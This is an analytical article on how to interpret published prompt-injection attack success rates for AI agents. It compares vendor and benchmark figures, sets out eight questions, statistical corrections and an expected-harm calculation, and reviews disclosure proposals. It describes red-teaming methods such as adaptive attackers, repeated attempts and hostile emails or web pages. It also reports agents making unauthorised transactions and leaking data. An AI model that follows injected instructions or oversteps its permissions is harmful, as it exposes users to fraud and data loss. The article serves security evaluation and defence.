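When D is 7, the threshold for adequate defence, the score equals B. So if two agents are equally exposed and equally defended, the one that could do twice as much damage gets twice the score, and a higher score counts as better. Agents score higher for capability that comes with matching protection, so the scores can't rank them by how likely an attack is to succeed.

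The lethal trifecta likewise describes what a hijacked agent could do. An agent can meet all three conditions and still ignore nearly every hostile instruction. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) missed this distinction when it claimed in its headline that only 11% of agents "survive a single hostile document". The reviewers had not tested how the 100 agents responded to a hostile document.

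In the review, Neelou and colleagues found that 83% of claimed defences lacked independent verification, or were "not publicly verifiable". Neelou told Help Net Security that verification here means evidence from public sources rather than confidential vendor documents. A defence in the 83% may work well, but customers have no public evidence to check it. The scoring rules therefore give a defence at most 2 of 3 points if only the vendor's documentation supports it.

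Published evidence also affects the attack-surface score, but in the opposite direction. A known vulnerability makes an agent look more exposed, a penalty that doesn't apply to agents nobody has studied. Neelou and colleagues therefore advise buyers to treat a lack of known vulnerabilities as a sign that an agent is unexamined, not that it is safe.

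## How to read a published rate

An organisation choosing an agent has to rely largely on published attack success rates, but there is no industry standard for measuring them. VentureBeat illustrated the problem by comparing what four developers had disclosed by spring 2026. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963, meaning 3.7% of attacks succeeded. Anthropic reported that 31.5% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser succeeded. Although the second rate is more than eight times the first, the two can't be used to rank the models, because OpenAI tested known attacks on connected services, while Anthropic had professional red-teamers attack a browser agent with its safeguards off.

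### Eight questions to ask

It helps to ask these questions in order, because an early answer can make the rest unnecessary.

1. Who is the attacker, and which channel do they control? In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI highlights that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of direct injections. The attacker in that test is a user trying to override a product's rules, so the figure is no guide to hostile emails or web pages.

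2. Did the attacker adapt, and to what? Testers can tune attacks to the model being tested, to an older model, or to the whole product with its safeguards on. Only the last of these shows how well the product resists someone who can practise on it.

3. How many attempts did the attacker get? On Gray Swan's benchmark, Anthropic gives a rate of 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% for Claude Opus 5. These look similar until the reader learns that the first is for one attempt and the second for fifteen.

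4. What is the unit? OpenAI divides the number of successful attacks by the number of queries to the defending model, while others divide by runs, sessions or scenarios. Robustness scores also need converting. A rise from 0.98 to 0.99 looks trivial, but it halves the number of successful attacks.

5. Which version of the model did the testers use, and in which harness? OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for updates released in August, distinguishes two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol. Paying ChatGPT users received the new one, while the coding agent Codex still ran the July version. Tests change too. According to CAISI's *Technical Blog*, its staff fixed several bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios before using them, so two "AgentDojo" rates may come from different tests.

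6. Were safeguards on, and which ones? For Opus 4.8 in a browser with extended thinking, Anthropic reported a rate of 0.5% with safeguards in May and 0.08% with auto mode in July. That is about six successes in 1,290 attempts compared with one. VentureBeat adds that a company using the model through Anthropic's programming interface gets neither set of safeguards.

7. What counted as success? In one experiment in *BrowseSafe++*, the researchers counted an injection as followed if the agent made any move towards obeying it. By that measure, Claude Sonnet 5 followed the original injections on at least 19.74% of pages. In another experiment the attacker's whole goal had to be met, and the original injections succeeded in 2.05% of tasks. The first experiment also told the agent not to pause for confirmation, so the definition of success may not explain the whole gap.

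8. Who chose the attacks, and who paid for the test? A company with an interest in the result doesn't need to falsify anything, because it can choose a test that suits it.

Few published rates come with answers to all eight questions. When an answer is missing, a reader can try each plausible one and see whether the conclusion changes.

The question about versions, for instance, affects OpenAI's April 2026 score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5 on its Connectors test. In the GPT-5.6 card, published in July, GPT-5.5 scores 1.000 on a test with the same name. OpenAI says its comparison values come from recent versions of older models, so GPT-5.5 may have improved after its release, but the test may also have changed. Either way, a reader would find a measurable weakness in the model only from the April score.

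### Case one: OpenAI's internal test and Gray Swan's benchmark

OpenAI's internal test with GPT-Red and Gray Swan's benchmark of replayed attacks both measure indirect injection, and four OpenAI models have results on both.

The third column of the table shows the highest attack success rate to expect within 15 attempts if the tests differed only in the number of attempts. It is calculated by applying the formula for repeated attempts to the internal rate. The internal rates for Terra and Luna come from TechRepublic.

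| Model | Internal test, per query | Ceiling for 15 attempts | Benchmark, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 44% | 27.0% (OpenAI), 20.0% (Anthropic) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 40% | 30.4% (Anthropic) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 36% | 43.9% (Anthropic) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 3% | 8.5% (OpenAI) |

For Sol, the number of attempts could explain the whole difference between 3.77% and 27.0%. Both benchmark rates are well below the ceiling, as expected if some scenarios are easier to break than others. Anthropic's single-attempt rate for Sol, 3.1%, supports this explanation because it is close to the 3.77% from the other test, which also counts roughly one attempt at a time.

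For Astra, the number of attempts doesn't fully explain the gap between the two rates. An attacker who succeeds 0.21% of the time should succeed within 15 attempts at most about 3% of the time, but the benchmark's rate is 8.5%. If a few assumptions hold, the attacks or scenarios must also differ.

The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is at most the sum of the chances for each attempt, which is 15 × 0.21%, or about 3.2%. This limit holds even if the attempts aren't independent, as long as their average success rate is 0.21%.

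The conclusion depends on treating one query as one attempt. OpenAI describes the internal result as an average success rate per attempt, which supports this assumption. But if an attempt against Astra took three queries on average, the rate per attempt would be about 0.6%. The ceiling for 15 attempts would then be about 9%, and the number of attempts could explain the result after all.

The comparison also depends on both tests having used the same model under the same conditions. OpenAI had safeguards on for the benchmark. If the internal test ran without them, the benchmark's attacks are even harder for Astra to resist than they appear from the figures. However, the 8.5% is an average over scenarios, and a few weak ones can account for most of it. If OpenAI's version of the benchmark had the same 28 scenarios as Anthropic's, attacks that always succeeded in two or three of them would be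 enough to produce about that rate.

If the assumptions hold, the attacks are a more likely explanation for the difference in success rates than the scenarios. OpenAI says its internal scenarios resemble those of the public competition, although the benchmark uses newer ones. But the attackers are quite different, and OpenAI trained Astra to resist the kind of attacks GPT-Red produces.

The three GPT-5.6 models rank differently on each test, which also suggests that the tests measure different things. Luna had the lowest attack success rate in the internal test and Sol the highest. On the benchmark in Anthropic's card, the order is reversed, and Luna's rate is above its ceiling. OpenAI's older test of search and function-calling gives a third order, with failure rates of 5.4% for Terra, 9.0% for Sol and 10.3% for Luna.

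Chance may explain the order in the internal test. The three rates are within one percentage point of each other, and OpenAI doesn't state how many queries they are based on. Training on GPT-Red's attacks may also have made all three models about equally resistant to GPT-Red, while their resistance to unfamiliar attacks may still depend on their capability. Luna may also be less able to complete some of the attacker's tasks, which would make it look more secure than it is.

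Someone who wants to run an agent on Luna to save money should therefore give the benchmark more weight than the internal test. The benchmark results come from a competitor's system card, but Luna also ranks last in OpenAI's own function-calling test.

### Case two: Claude Sonnet 5 in a browser

In Anthropic's browser test, red-teamers succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 9 of 129 scenarios (7.0%) within ten attempts, with extended thinking on and safeguards off. In *BrowseSafe++*, revised attacks succeeded in 30.66% of all tasks, but in 7.90% of tasks where the goal was to change something in the application, such as a file or a message.

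There are several reasons not to treat the match between 7.0% and 7.90% as proof, even though the figures come from different companies and the *BrowseSafe++* researchers have no reason to favor Anthropic's model.

The most important difference is that attackers had ten attempts per scenario in Anthropic's test and up to 64 in the other. In Anthropic's test, about 12 of 1,290 attempts succeeded, spread over nine scenarios, so at least six of the nine had only one successful attack. This suggests that attacks on some other scenarios probably failed by luck and would have succeeded with more attempts. At the same success rate per attempt, 64 attempts would break at most about 45% of the scenarios. With 64 attempts, Anthropic's test could therefore have given anything from 7% to about 45%, not necessarily a figure close to 7.90%.

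The samples are also small. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 3.7% to 12.7% for Anthropic's result and from 5.3% to 11.6% for the other, so the true rates could differ by a factor of two or three.

The goals may also not match. Anthropic uses a program in each environment to check whether the attack succeeded, which suits goals that change something, but it doesn't state that all its goals are of this kind. The 7.90% is a reasonable choice for comparison, but a reader who already knows both results can easily pick the subset that fits best.

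Finally, the set-ups differ in ways that could cancel out. Anthropic ran Sonnet 5 in Claude Cowork, where the agent saw attacks in screenshots or page text. The other researchers used a general-purpose sandbox that supplied the page as text, and they instructed the agent to treat what it retrieved as external information. Anthropic's attackers were skilled people, while the other researchers used a program that had detailed feedback on its failures. The published results show only that 30.66% and 7.0% don't contradict each other. Finding out whether the two tests agree would require running both kinds of attack in both harnesses with the same number of attempts.

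### From a rate to expected harm

TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in a test, not the probability of a breach in a product. To estimate its own risk, an organisation also needs to know how often its agent meets hostile text, how many attempts an attacker can make, what the agent has permission to do, and what one success would cost. For each kind of attack,

expected harm per year = attacks per year × success rate × cost of one success.

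The success rate and the number of attacks must use the same unit. If an attacker sends ten emails and needs only one to work, an organisation can count the ten emails as one attack and use the rate at which at least one of ten attempts succeeds.

This example is invented, apart from two rates. A company's agent opens a million web pages a year, reads email and can pay invoices. About eight of those pages contain an injection, at the rate Khodayari and colleagues found in a public web archive. Twice a year, an attacker who has practised on the same agent sends it ten hostile emails. The chance that at least one of the ten works is 7%, a rate taken from Anthropic's browser result for Sonnet 5.

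| Attack (invented example) | Attacks per year | Success rate | Expected successes | Cost of one success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude text on a public web page | 8 | 1% | 0.08 | £500 | £40 |
| Ten emails from a practised attacker | 2 | 7% | 0.14 | £250,000 | £35,000 |

Two email attacks a year account for almost all the expected harm, and the million web pages account for very little. If the company switches to a model that halves the email attacks' success rate, the expected harm from those attacks falls to £17,500. If it keeps the model but allows payments only to existing suppliers, so that a successful attack costs £10,000, that harm falls to £1,400. In this example, restricting permissions helps the company more than choosing a better model.

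TechRepublic recommends that the application's own code check each tool request against what the user is authorised to do, and that a person approve payments, data exports and destructive actions. OpenAI has published some evidence on a softer measure, a written policy that tells the model when to ask for approval. In workplace tests with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions, the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. But Astra's rate of data leaks barely changed, at 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. These were not prompt injection tests, but they suggest that an organisation should check a restriction separately for each kind of harm it fears.

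An expected value can also be misleading. The invented company has about a 14% chance of at least one successful email attack in a year, so it would lose nothing in most years but £250,000 or more in a bad one. The estimates are also rough, because few organisations know how many practised attackers they face. A tenfold error in that number matters more than the difference between a 7% and an 8% success rate.

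In a large deployment, many agents may fail together. Suppose 500 agents running on the same model read the same poisoned page, and the published attack success rate is 1%. On average, five agents will follow the injected instruction. If each run succeeds or fails independently, the actual number will usually be close to five. But if one attack text in a hundred works nearly every time and the rest fail, the page will usually hijack no agents and occasionally nearly all 500. The average success rate is the same in both cases, but an organisation that could not cope with 500 failures at once should plan for the second.

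Safeguards can also block harmless pages. The detector in *BrowseSafe++* flagged 6.93% of clean pages. At that rate, it would block about 69,000 harmless pages a year at the invented company while stopping at most eight hostile ones. The real number might be lower, because the test's clean pages are copies of attacked pages with the injection removed, which may be harder to classify than ordinary pages. The paper also describes a setting that flags only 0.88% of clean pages, which would still block nearly 9,000 a year.

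### Proposals for what developers should disclose

VentureBeat advises buyers to ask every vendor for an attack success rate for each surface, with and without safeguards, and for a description of the attacker's method. Buyers should also get written confirmation of which rate applies to their integration. VentureBeat suggests requiring in any tender that the vendor has tested with an adaptive attacker and that someone outside the company has tried to break the product. Buyers should then run their own test with a pass mark set in advance, since their prompts, permissions and data differ from the vendor's.

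CAISI recommends that evaluators develop attacks for the specific system they are testing, report results for each malicious task as well as the average, and repeat attacks when a real attacker could do so with little effort. It also wants the research community to keep improving shared test frameworks.

Neither set of proposals would answer all eight questions. Readers would often still not know the exact model version, whether attackers could revise their attacks with safeguards on, or whether the developer had trained the model against the same attacker. It would also help to know how much harmless work the safeguards blocked.

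The most useful addition would be the number of successes in each scenario. Suppose that an attacker made n attempts at a scenario and c of them succeeded. The chance that k attempts picked at random from those n include at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A scenario with 3 successes in 200 attempts, for example, gives about 14% for ten attempts. By averaging this over all scenarios, a reader could convert a test with 200 attempts into a rate for ten and compare it with a test that allowed only ten. The calculation assumes that later attempts are no better than earlier ones, so it would be less accurate for an attacker who improves during the test. The same counts would also show whether the successes are concentrated in a few scenarios.

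Publishing these counts would require no new experiments and would not reveal the attacks. OpenAI already does something similar for jailbreaks in the Astra card, which shows how the rate at which the model resists attacks changes with the number of attempts. For its internal prompt injection test, OpenAI gives only the average per query.

The main obstacle is probably commercial. As VentureBeat notes, the highest rates published in spring 2026 came from Anthropic, which had also disclosed the most. As long as disclosure is voluntary, a developer that publishes results from a hard test can look worse than one that publishes results from an easy test or none at all. A common standard would reduce this disadvantage, but only if every developer had to use attacks of similar strength.

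### Commercial interests on both sides

Developers benefit from low attack success rates, and they can emphasise the lowest ones without saying anything false, as OpenAI did with its 0.05% rate for direct attacks. The Decoder, reporting on the same research, pointed out that about 3.8% of stronger injections still succeed, which adds up over hundreds or thousands of attempts.

Security companies benefit when agents look vulnerable. NeuralTrust warns that Sol is less robust on function-calling than on Connectors, and calls function-calling the surface where agents operate. But according to OpenAI, the function-calling test uses stronger attacks, so the lower score doesn't show that function-calling is more dangerous. The function-calling score had also risen from 0.423 for GPT-5.1 to 0.910 for Sol. VentureBeat's article quotes an executive of another security company, CrowdStrike, who warns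 that adopting AI gives attackers more targets.

Some organisations have an interest in both low and high attack success rates. Perplexity benefits if browser agents like its own seem safe enough to use, but the detector in *BrowseSafe++* looks more valuable if agents without it are easy to hijack.

These interests affect which tests a company runs and publicises more than they affect the counts. Results that go against the publisher's interest therefore deserve extra weight. For example, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor in the coding test. *BrowseSafe++* reported that, even with its own detector in place, the attacking program succeeded in 69.63% of tasks within 16 attempts.
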